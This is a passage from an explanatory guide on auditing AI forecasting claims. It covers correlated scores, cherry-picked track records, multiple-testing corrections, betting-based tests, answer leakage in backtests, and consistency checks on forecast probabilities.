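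Suppose the score differences for any two countries in the same month have a correlation of only 0.05. A year's 1,200 forecasts then carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 200

The 99 is the number of other countries in the same month. The auditor would now need nearly a year and a half of forecasts instead of three months.

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* shows how strong the effect can be. The company compared its forecasts with prices on the betting exchange Kalshi on 26 February 2026 and placed simulated bets where the two disagreed, taking 24 positions worth about $50,000. Four of them, with 31% of the money, concerned the US Senate race in Texas, and all four favoured Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico for the Democratic nomination. At the listed prices, a Crockett win would have brought in at least $22,600, and a Talarico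 win would have cost between $4,700 and $15,700. Six more positions formed pairs about the same person or policy, such as two on whether Ali Khamenei would remain Iran's supreme leader.

FutureSearch describes the range of subjects as a strength, and it hoped for a clear signal "within a month or two". Over that period, one primary election could have determined whether the portfolio made or lost money, however good or bad the other forecasts were.

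Auditors can allow for shared events by treating each event, or each month, as a single unit. A common way to measure uncertainty is to repeatedly draw random samples from the results and see how much the score changes. If the auditor draws whole months instead of single forecasts, forecasts that succeeded or failed together stay together. FutureSearch drew single questions when it calculated the margins of error for its 2,386-question test. The questions all date from late April or May 2026, so many probably depend on the same news, and the true margins are probably wider than it calculated.

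### The stock-tip scheme

In an old swindle, someone writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that its price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week, the swindler writes only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions. That person may reason that the chance of guessing all ten is 1 in 1,024, and pay a lot for the eleventh. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for the other 1,023 people, who each received a wrong prediction.

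The same thing can happen without dishonesty. If 1,024 developers each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got all ten right. That developer would sincerely believe in the system, and the others would have nothing to announce.

AI vendors have several ways to end up with the lucky letter:

- **Many models.** A developer can run hundreds of versions of a system and sell the one with the best record so far.
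- **Many accounts.** A trader can open ten accounts, bet differently in each and show customers the one that grew. On Polymarket, outsiders can see each account's trades but often not who owns it. Kalshi checks its customers' identities, which makes extra accounts harder to open, but it doesn't publish each customer's full trading history.
- **Many entries.** A vendor can enter a contest several times, or enter anonymously and reveal its name only if it does well. FutureSearch discloses that its rank on ForecastBench, 19th of 506, is that of its best bot. The leader's name on that list is simply "model-4".
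- **A chosen start date.** Suppose a fund has a 50% chance of beating the market in any month. It has a 1.6% chance of doing so in six particular months chosen beforehand, but a 15% chance of having six winning months in a row at some point in two years.

A complete list of results can rule out luck even if the vendor did not always win. Metaculus runs a two-week contest for bots called MiniBench, and FutureSearch lists its placings in 11 scored rounds from June to October 2026. It came first three times, and its worst results were 10th of 178 and 17th of 407. If it had listed only the three wins, they could have been picked from dozens of attempts. The full list is stronger evidence because FutureSearch finished in the top 6% every time, and a bot of average skill would have almost no chance of doing that. An auditor should still check on Metaculus whether the company entered any rounds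 before June.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

If someone tests 20 independent, worthless versions of a system at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of attempts, so with 20 attempts a result needs a p-value below 0.25%.

The number of questions needed grows much more slowly than the number of attempts. For a true advantage of 0.02 and a spread of 0.15, correcting for 20 attempts raises the number of questions needed from 440 to about 840. Correcting for 527 attempts, the number of ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested, raises it to about 1,270. A vendor with a real advantage and a long record can therefore disclose how many versions it tried and still show that its advantage is real.

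The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the attempts overlap, as versions of one system usually do. An auditor searching a whole leaderboard for good systems may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the entries it selects. One false discovery among eleven may be acceptable to a buyer drawing up a shortlist, but not to someone about to rely on a single system.

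Both methods require the number of attempts, which outsiders seldom know. Lachanski and Pav could count the combinations in the Twitter mood study only because Bollen and colleagues had described most of them. A public log of sealed predictions shows the auditor how many forecasts the vendor made, but the vendor still has to disclose how many systems it tested before choosing one to log.

### Trading strategies fitted to past data

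Finance has the best-studied version of this problem, because testing another trading rule on old prices takes almost no effort. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, López de Prado and colleagues worked out how good the best of many worthless rules will look. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by how much that return varies. Investors generally regard a ratio of 1 over several years as good.

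A worthless rule has a true ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over y years will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 / √y, which is 0.45 over five years. The best of 45 independent worthless rules will, on average, be 2.2 standard deviations above zero, a ratio of about 1. A researcher who tries more than 45 rules on five years of data, which takes a computer a few seconds, should therefore expect to find a worthless rule that looks good.

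Holding back some of the data doesn't help if the researcher keeps adjusting the rule and retesting it on that data. Bailey and López de Prado also proposed a "deflated" Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of rules tried, the length of the record and any tendency towards rare, large losses.

Selection bias can also come from the variables used in a strategy. Many studies of machine learning in finance predict returns using variables that earlier researchers had already found to work on the same historical data. In *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2022) instead built strategies from a broad set of accounting-based signals, without knowing which would later prove useful. These strategies still made significant profits, but much smaller ones than earlier studies had reported.

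### Testing by betting

The tests described so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of questions in advance. An auditor who checks every week and stops as soon as the result is significant will eventually find an advantage that isn't there. A test based on betting avoids this problem.

If Kalshi's prices are right, a contract costing 30 cents pays out a dollar 30% of the time, and no way of betting makes money on average. A bettor who never adds money and never borrows then has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying their starting money by c. If someone had a 10% chance of reaching 20 times their starting money, they could stop whenever they got there and would finish with at least twice their money on average, which is impossible if every bet is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. It holds even if the bets are on related events, the bettor changes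 strategy, or the auditor looks at the account every day, and trading fees can only lower the chance.

Growing a stake 20-fold is therefore evidence against the prices at the 5% level, and growing it 100-fold at the 1% level. Glenn Shafer recommended this approach for science in general in *Testing by Betting* (2021).

The auditor can give the vendor one imaginary dollar and bet it on each forecast. If the vendor's probability is p and the comparison probability is q, the auditor multiplies the dollar by p / q when the event happens and by (1 − p) / (1 − q) when it doesn't. If the vendor gives Country A a 25% chance of unrest and the base rate is 10%, the dollar becomes $2.50 after unrest and 83 cents otherwise. If the true chance is 10%, the average result is exactly one dollar.

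For 100 countries in the same month, the auditor splits the dollar into 100 equal bets. This keeps the test valid even if the countries are not independent, for example because unrest spreads across borders. With the invented vendor's better system, the 20 risky countries would on average double their share of the money and the other 80 would increase theirs by about 6%. The total would grow by 25% in a typical month and pass $20 after 14 months, when the auditor could reject the claim that every country's risk is 10%.

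Other researchers have adapted the method to compare two forecasters who may both be wrong. *Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) applies it to rain forecasts. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) calculates a range for the average difference between two forecasters' scores, and tries it on baseball and weather forecasts. The range remains valid however often someone checks it, so an auditor could publish one every month and stop when it excluded zero.

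### From $35 to $2 million

The founder who told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi was from Preseen. The company's lead investor gives a slightly lower figure. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, writes that Theo Summer, one of Preseen's two founders, made "roughly $1.9 million" in seven months, before the company existed.

Taken at face value, this is a 54,000-fold increase. If Kalshi's prices were right, a single account that its owner had named in advance would have had at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of growing that much. Such growth would be very strong evidence against the prices, much stronger than a contest win.

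However, Summer's account became known because it had grown. Winning 16 even-money bets in a row, staking everything each time, would also turn $35 into more than $2 million. If 65,536 people tried this at fair prices, on average one would succeed, just as one of the 1,024 recipients sees ten correct calls. Kalshi has many customers, although few would risk everything 16 times.

If later deposits brought Summer's total deposits to $35,000, the increase would be 54-fold and the limit about 1 in 54. If he opened the account after losing money in others, the auditor would have to count those losses too.

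An auditor could use the trading record to distinguish a lucky streak from skill. If the account grew at a steady rate, it doubled about every two weeks, and the last four doublings produced 94% of the profit. The auditor would want to know whether that money came from hundreds of separate bets or from a few large ones. Neither Alexander nor Agarwal provides a list of trades, and no independent check of the account appears to be public. Summer could easily make a check possible by downloading his complete Kalshi history, including deposits, while an auditor watched.

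Preseen also has a public forecasting record. Agarwal points out that it "publishes its scores, and other people keep them". Its bot came first of 164 in Metaculus' FutureEval contest in autumn 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 it won Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions that people also entered. Agarwal has money in the company, but Metaculus keeps those results and anyone can look them up. They make skill a more plausible explanation than luck for the trader's Kalshi profit, but they don't confirm the amount or how he made it.

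A new test would need little money. Preseen could name a new Kalshi account, deposit $35 and let an auditor follow it. Reaching $700 would be significant at the 5% level, and reaching $3,500 at the 1% level. At the old pace, the account would pass $700 within two months. It might take longer now. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. But he was talking about another 100,000-fold gain on $2 million, and small bets are much easier to place than large ones.

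### A portfolio that beat the stock market

The claim about beating the stock market by 25% came from FutureSearch, whose *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* gives more detail. On 5 August 2025, the company's AI forecast the revenues, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. FutureSearch then built a hypothetical portfolio that bought the most undervalued shares and bet against the most overvalued ones, balanced to avoid favouring any industry. By May 2026, the portfolio had an annualised return of 21% beyond what the market's movements explained, and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1.

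FutureSearch could not have fitted its forecasts to the returns, because the forecasts came first. A worthless portfolio would have roughly a 0.3% chance of reaching a ratio of 3.1 over about nine months, so the result is good evidence if this was the only portfolio. If the company had tried 20 independent worthless portfolios, the chance that at least one did so well would be about 6%. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in the edited interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the company published its share rankings online in August 2025, some behind a paywall. An auditor should check whether it also fixed the number of shares, their weights and the trading dates then, because the same rankings could produce many different portfolios.

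FutureSearch placed no real trades, so the result leaves out the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to sell short. For large American companies held for months, these costs would probably take only a small part of the 21%. A greater weakness is that FutureSearch chose all the positions on one day. If the undervalued companies had something in common besides their industry, such as low debt, one trend could have raised most of their share prices together.

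Schwarz is more cautious than the claim suggests. In the interview, he calls the portfolio's performance extremely good but says it shows only how well one method worked ten months earlier. The founder had also told Alexander that the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket "by similar margins". Schwarz reports hundreds of trades, which the company publishes, but says that profits fluctuate wildly and the sample is small. A buyer should give that statement more weight because the company had an incentive to make a stronger one.

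### Forecasting or fast trading?

Even a complete record of real profits would not show that a system forecasts well. According to Schwarz, most AIs making money on Polymarket are not trying to predict the future better than anyone else. Some are market makers, which might offer to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and earn the difference whatever the event's outcome. Others exploit inconsistent prices or trade on news before the price moves. Alexander suggests that AIs also profit from diligence, because a person may need hours to find one mispriced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

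The betting test cannot separate these explanations. Someone who takes advantage of a price that is ten minutes out of date can multiply their money without being able to forecast next month's events.

One of FutureSearch's largest simulated bets may have required no forecasting. It was against the United States taking control of any part of Greenland "before January 2027", which had a 41% chance according to Kalshi's price and 10% according to the company's AI. But FutureSearch also lists a Kalshi market on the same question, with the deadline "before 2027", priced at 15%. Unless the two markets had different rules, anyone who compared the prices could have seen that one was wrong. The AI's research included looking up prices on other prediction markets, so some of its disagreements with Kalshi may reflect better prices elsewhere.

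FutureSearch designed other parts of its pipeline to test forecasting. It leaves out markets that close within ten days, sports, cryptocurrencies, and questions where insiders probably know the answer. Its simulation also buys only at prices that were on offer, which left about half of its $100,000 unspent because too few people were willing to trade.

With a vendor's full trading history, an auditor can look for the source of the profit in three ways:

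1. Recalculate the profit as if every trade had happened an hour later, and then a day later, at the prices available then. Profits from stale prices and fast reactions will mostly disappear, while profits from long-range forecasts will mostly remain.
2. Separate the trades in which the vendor accepted someone else's offer from those in which it posted an offer and waited. If most of the profit came from posted offers that it soon closed out, it was probably market-making.
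3. Compare the vendor's recorded probabilities with the market price at the time of each trade, and score both against the outcomes.

The third check is the most relevant for a customer who wants forecasts and does not intend to trade. It works only if the vendor recorded its probabilities at the time, because a list of trades shows only which side the vendor took and how much it bet.

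## Tests on past events and leaked answers

A vendor that did not record its probabilities at the time may offer to recreate them. It runs its current system on last year's questions, tells the system to forecast as if the events had not happened yet, and scores the answers. Such a backtest can take an afternoon. The invented vendor might need nearly a year and a half of live forecasts to show the same skill, and by then it would probably have replaced its language model. Developers therefore use backtests to choose between versions, and vendors advertise the results.

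A system tested on past events may already have the answers. A language model's training data cover much of the web, and a search engine gives it access to much of the rest. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected examples of how later information leaks into these backtests. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that removing it would lower any published score, but argue that such leaks make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

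### How the answers get in

The outcome of a past event may be in a model's training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when that data should end, to warn users about stale information, but they do not guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The two governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the official cutoff, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess.

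Developers and vendors can also give a model information from after its cutoff. For example, the standing instructions in Anthropic's chat app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. A vendor also leaks answers if it trains a model further on resolved questions, because a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries.

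The safest rule is to test a model only on events after its release, but this leaves few questions for the newest models. If the invented vendor switched to a model released on 1 October 2026, only two complete months of forecasts, 200 in total, would be available to test by early December.

Search is harder to control. Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but they often rely on the date that a page reports, and editors update pages without changing that date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee did not announce until October. An old page can also carry new comments, adverts or links to recent stories.

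Even an unedited page can reveal later events through its position in search results. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. In a backtest of the invented vendor's system, a search about Country A in June might put an obscure article on bread prices first because thousands of people linked to it after the riots in July.

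Filtering out pages that obviously contain information from after the forecast date solves only part of this. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated, and a live forecaster would have had to work with that earlier version. A vendor could instead search an archive of pages saved before each forecast date, using simple word matching or an old ranking program, though the search results would probably be worse. Databases need the same care. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer contain the original figures.

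A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in published test sets. One set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which only a war could have settled that early. At least 3.8% of that set's questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for similar reasons.

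Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right by exploiting such biases. The invented vendor's monthly questions avoid the problem if it tests every country in every month, but not if it starts from a list of past riots.

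A system may also find other people's forecasts. From May 2023, users of the betting site Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a system copies a price that dates from before its forecast, any claim that it matches human forecasters is circular, though the copying is not leakage. Copying a later price is also leakage, because the price may already have moved most of the way to the answer.

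### FiveThirtyNine

On 9 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, announced "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" called FiveThirtyNine. The name played on FiveThirtyEight, the website that made the election forecaster Nate Silver famous. Silver had recently said that superhuman AI forecasting was still 15 or 20 years away.

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple forecasting system. The researchers told GPT-4o to behave like an AI that was superhuman at forecasting and had it search for news and opinion articles. GPT-4o then listed reasons the event might or might not happen, weighed them, adjusted for the negativity of news coverage and gave a probability.

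Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, which they took to be GPT-4o's cutoff, and limited its searches to articles from before a certain date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, so the bot matched the crowd but did not beat it. They called the bot superhuman because they considered crowds of experienced forecasters mostly superhuman.

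The Brier scores (lower is better) were also close, and the bot beat the crowd only after a final adjustment rescaled its probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bot scored 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952. Nobody had applied the same adjustment to the crowd's forecasts.

Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on forecasting with language models, ran the center's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson became Speaker in late October 2023, and one of the Metaculus questions was about that election. Other critics got the model to give information about a November 2023 earthquake, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday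 9/16/24* (2024).

The search engine could also have leaked answers. One example question in the announcement was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. One reader searched Google for the subject and limited the results to before October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 with updates from 19 April 2024. The center's code checked the dates embedded in web pages, but this page's embedded date was also from 2022.

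One of the researchers said they had screened out leaked articles more rigorously than the critics assumed, though their four-page technical report gave few details. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, stood by the word "superhuman", which in the announcement meant accuracy at around the crowd's level, not superiority in every respect. According to the announcement, the bot did poorly on recent events and on questions that were close to resolving, which could explain some of Halawi's result if he used many such questions.

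Halawi reported his test informally in a social media thread. The crowd also scored worse on his questions, so they were harder. But the bot and the crowd answered the same 324 questions, and the bot's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of a forecaster who always says 50%. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.054 between the bot and the crowd, which would be more than three standard errors from zero even if the differences between their scores on each question had a standard deviation of 0.3.

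The new test does not show why the bot did worse. Leaked answers may have raised its score on the first test, or its background knowledge may have been more out of date for the newer questions. Either way, the second result was the better guide for customers, because they ask about events that have not happened.

FutureSearch examined this claim and three others from 2024. It disclosed a conflict of interest, because a simple program with superhuman accuracy would make much of the company's work obsolete. It also corrected an error in its account of how the center had calculated the crowd's score. Still, its main objections are easy to check. One paper treated two sets of forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By that standard, a forecaster with a score of 0.17 would count as no better than one who always says 50%. Another paper compared people's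 forecasts from 15 April 2024 with AI forecasts from a later date, and relied on Google's date filter to exclude news published in between.

FutureSearch concluded that no autonomous AI was likely to be "close to the accuracy of a top 2% Metaculus forecaster". The professionals led that year's live contests, which supported this conclusion. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls the center's method "highly contested" and cites the risk of leakage as a reason to prefer live questions.

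### A more careful backtest

A year later AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, took more precautions. Its report, *AIA Forecaster*, describes a live test and a program that checks the system's search results for leaked information. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. The researchers estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of the search results.

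That figure is low, but a system reads many results for each question. If each result independently has a 1.65% chance of containing a leak, a forecast that draws on 20 results has a 28% chance of including at least one leak, and one that draws on 100 has an 81% chance. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few heavily reported events, and many of them reveal nothing useful.

An auditor can also work out how much leakage would change the conclusion. If a system finds the answer to a question on which it would otherwise have said 50%, its Brier score on that question improves by 0.25. If this happened on 1.2% of questions, it would produce the whole lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters. It would have to happen on about 9% of questions to turn a true deficit of 0.02 into that lead. So leakage could easily explain the lead, but it would take much more leakage to undermine the claim of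 rough equality.

The live test used 64 prediction-market questions between 15 and 26 August 2025. The system scored 0.1002, but the researchers say 64 markets are too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. With a spread of 0.15 in the score differences across questions, a test of that size could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.05. The test also included no superforecasters, so it could not confirm the headline result. *AI forecasting in 2026* judges that the report handled these problems better than other claims of parity, but does not accept it as conclusive.

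### Telling a model to forget

Vendors could test a model on far more questions if it could ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only information from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest after it. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

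The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, including 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. This is a problem for backtests of unrest forecasts, which are closest to the political questions.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed leaked answers, and more than 98% of the explanations the researchers checked contained nothing from after the date. Models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning mentioned later events least often but had the largest remaining gap, 0.097 in Brier score compared with 0.067 for the others. An auditor who finds no mention of later events in a vendor's explanations therefore has little evidence that the model didn't use knowledge of them.

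The newer questions might simply have been harder. To test this, Li and colleagues used questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse on questions that were new to both models. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have benefited from knowing more about late 2024 in general, not only the answers. But the instruction had ruled out using that knowledge too, so the instruction failed under either explanation.

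### Tracing leaked claims

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, offer a way to measure how much leaked information influences a forecast. Their program works in four steps:

1. It splits the model's explanation into single factual claims.
2. It searches for the date when each claim first became public.
3. It runs the forecast again with different combinations of the claims, to find how much each one moves the result on average.
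4. It adds up the influence of the claims that became public after the forecast date, as a share of the total.

Suppose that, in a test with a forecast date of 30 June, the invented vendor's system puts the chance of unrest in Country A at 70%. Its explanation lists a rise in bread prices in May, a strike call in June and a curfew on 9 July. If the curfew accounts for half of the total influence, the leakage rate is 50%.

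Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 2,769 questions. Giving the models date-filtered search increased leakage on the older questions, from 5.2% to 13.1% for an Alibaba model. On the 827 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the leakage rate was below 1% without search and 17–18% with it. The models could not have learned those answers in training, so nearly all the leaked claims must have come through the search engine.

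The researchers then built a system called TimeSPEC, which checks each claim's date, discards late claims, searches for replacements, and bases its final forecast only on claims that passed. It cut leakage on the older questions by 83–89% compared with date-filtered search alone. For Alibaba's model, the leakage rate fell from 13.1% to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The score may have worsened partly because TimeSPEC removed leaked information and partly because it wrongly rejected useful evidence.

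The method checks only what a model writes down, so it can miss leaked knowledge. A model that remembers a riot could cite only bread prices and strikes from before the forecast date, choosing the facts that point to the right answer. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. One of the researchers, Bradly Stadie, also co-wrote *AIA Forecaster*, so he has an interest in showing that careful backtests are possible, though the results of the date filter test are unfavorable to them.

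### Correcting the score

Auditors can also look for leakage in a model's scores. The standard check compares scores on questions resolved before and after the model's training cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check raises false alarms. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the older half of their questions, by as much as 0.061.

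A model legitimately has more information about the months just before its cutoff than about what follows, and that information goes stale, so its forecasts can get worse after the cutoff even if no answers leaked. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate it from leakage, however many questions the test includes, so the auditor needs some outside reference.

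A sudden jump in error at the model's cutoff points to leakage, because memory of outcomes should stop there, while the benefit of recent training data should fade gradually. Auditors can also compare the system with one whose model cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose the invented vendor's system has a Brier score of 0.060 on unrest before its model's cutoff and 0.085 afterwards. A similar system, using a model with a cutoff before the whole test period, scores 0.075 and 0.085 on the same questions. Its score worsens by 0.010 because of recency and harder questions. The vendor's worsens by 0.025, and the extra 0.015 is the estimated leakage. Adding that to 0.060 gives an adjusted score of 0.075, the same as the comparison system's.

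The second model's knowledge must become outdated at about the same rate as the first's. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they compared it with a better-matched model, but the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

Their calculations also show why even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecaster's score. If an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. The benefit is greatest for surprising outcomes, which most impress customers.

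Zhang and Stadie planted leaks to check their methods. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document with the answer improved the first copy's Brier score on that question by about 0.01 on average, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The test for a jump at the cutoff detected the leak but estimated it at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024.

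Zhang and Stadie compared four leading commercial models with other companies' models and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. But when they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made live, they found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which they call "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". The tests that found no significant jump could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. An advantage of 0.02 is large among good forecasters, so a system could pass such a test and still seem better only because of leaked answers.

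Training a model only on text from before a given date prevents it from remembering the outcomes of later events. For financial backtests, Fu recommends dated collections of text and a rule that a system may use only documents available when it had to decide. Researchers can use dated models to learn whether a forecasting method works in principle. But such a model's cutoff has to come before every question in the test, and Zhang and Stadie point out that this makes it too outdated to stand in for a current commercial model. Dated training also doesn't prevent leaks through search.

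### What to ask about a backtest

The table gives questions that an auditor can put to any vendor, with answers that would support a result from the invented one.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| When did the developer release each language model in the system, and when did the test events happen? | "The newest model came out on 1 March 2026, and we tested April to September" |
| Did anyone train a model further on past questions? | "Only on questions that resolved before April" |
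| What could the system search? | "An archive of pages that we saved before each forecast date" |
| Who chose the questions, and could each have resolved either way by the time of the test? | "We tested all 100 countries every month, using resolution criteria from January" |
| Did the system see market prices or other people's forecasts? | "Yes, from the day of the forecast, and here is the score for copying them" |
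| How did you look for leaks, and what did you find? | "We checked the date of every claim. Here are the scores with and without the affected forecasts" |
| How many versions did you try on these events? | "Twelve, and here are all the results" |
| How has the same version done live? | "Here are its sealed forecasts for October and November" |

A vendor that says only that it told the model to ignore later events, or used a search engine's date filter, has not dealt with the problem of leaked answers. The auditor should treat its score as the best the system might achieve. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because leaked answers usually help. If the system can't beat the base rate even with possible leaks, it is unlikely to do so on events that haven't happened yet.

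Given the answers in the table, the invented vendor could say that its system had a Brier score of, say, 0.07 on 600 past forecasts, compared with 0.09 for the base rate. It could also reasonably claim that one version of its system was better than another, if the gap was large enough. It could not claim that the system matched superforecasters unless they had already forecast the same questions, because nobody can collect their forecasts after the event.

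Careful backtests seem to help somewhat in predicting live results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system from the vendor Lightning Rod that did well on held-out past questions and later came first in a live sports prediction contest. But this is only one success, and developers who run no backtests have also stayed competitive. A buyer can reasonably use a clean backtest to choose which vendors to put through a live trial.

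## Questioning a closed system from outside

An auditor can't score a forecast for 2040 until 2040. But if the hypothetical vendor lets subscribers enter their own questions, an auditor can find some kinds of error in an afternoon, without knowing any outcomes. Researchers call this black-box access because the auditor sees the system's answers but not how it produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access.

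### A guaranteed profit

Suppose the auditor asks how likely a coup in Country A is by the end of 2028, and the system answers 25%. In a new session, the auditor asks how likely one is by the end of 2030, and the system answers 20%. Any coup by the end of 2028 is also a coup by the end of 2030, so the second figure should not be lower than the first. At least one answer must be wrong, though the auditor doesn't know which.

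To see how serious the conflict is, we can treat each answer as the price of a contract that pays $1 if there is a coup by that date. A bettor sells the vendor the 2028 contract for 25 cents and buys the 2030 contract from it for 20 cents, gaining 5 cents up front.

| What happens | 2028 contract | 2030 contract | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coup by the end of 2030 | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | 5 cents |
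| A coup by the end of 2028 | Bettor pays $1 | Bettor receives $1 | 5 cents |
| The first coup comes in 2029 or 2030 | Nobody pays | Bettor receives $1 | $1.05 |

The bettor makes money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that one exists exactly when a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of contracts, which they prove is also the smallest change that would repair the forecasts. In this example, the bettor makes 5 cents on two $1 contracts, or 2.5 cents per dollar, and moving each answer by 2.5 points would make both 22.5%.

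The same approach works for other rules. The questions below are all about July in Country A.

| Rule | Questions | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Serious unrest; no serious unrest | 30% and 80% |
| Two events together are no likelier than either one | A rise in fuel prices; a rise and unrest | 40% and 45% |
| The chance of both events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | A rise; unrest if there is a rise; both | 40%, 50% and 10% (the last should be 20%) |
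| The overall chance is an average over the possible conditions | A rise; unrest with a rise; unrest without one; unrest | 40%, 50%, 10% and 15% (the last should be 26%) |

### How often systems fail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The probabilities that GPT-3.5-turbo gave for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100% in 53% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-4. Rewording a question changed GPT-4's answer by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. GPT-4 failed the check on conditional probabilities 59% of the time, only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 69%. That check had a stricter threshold, however, because it took the square root of the gap between two products of probabilities, so a gap of only four points counted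 as a strong violation.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring the board in certain positions should not affect who is winning, but in rare cases it changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by as much as 69%. So an excellent system can occasionally fail a consistency check badly. An auditor should measure how often a forecaster fails and by how much, rather than reject it over one inconsistent pair of answers.

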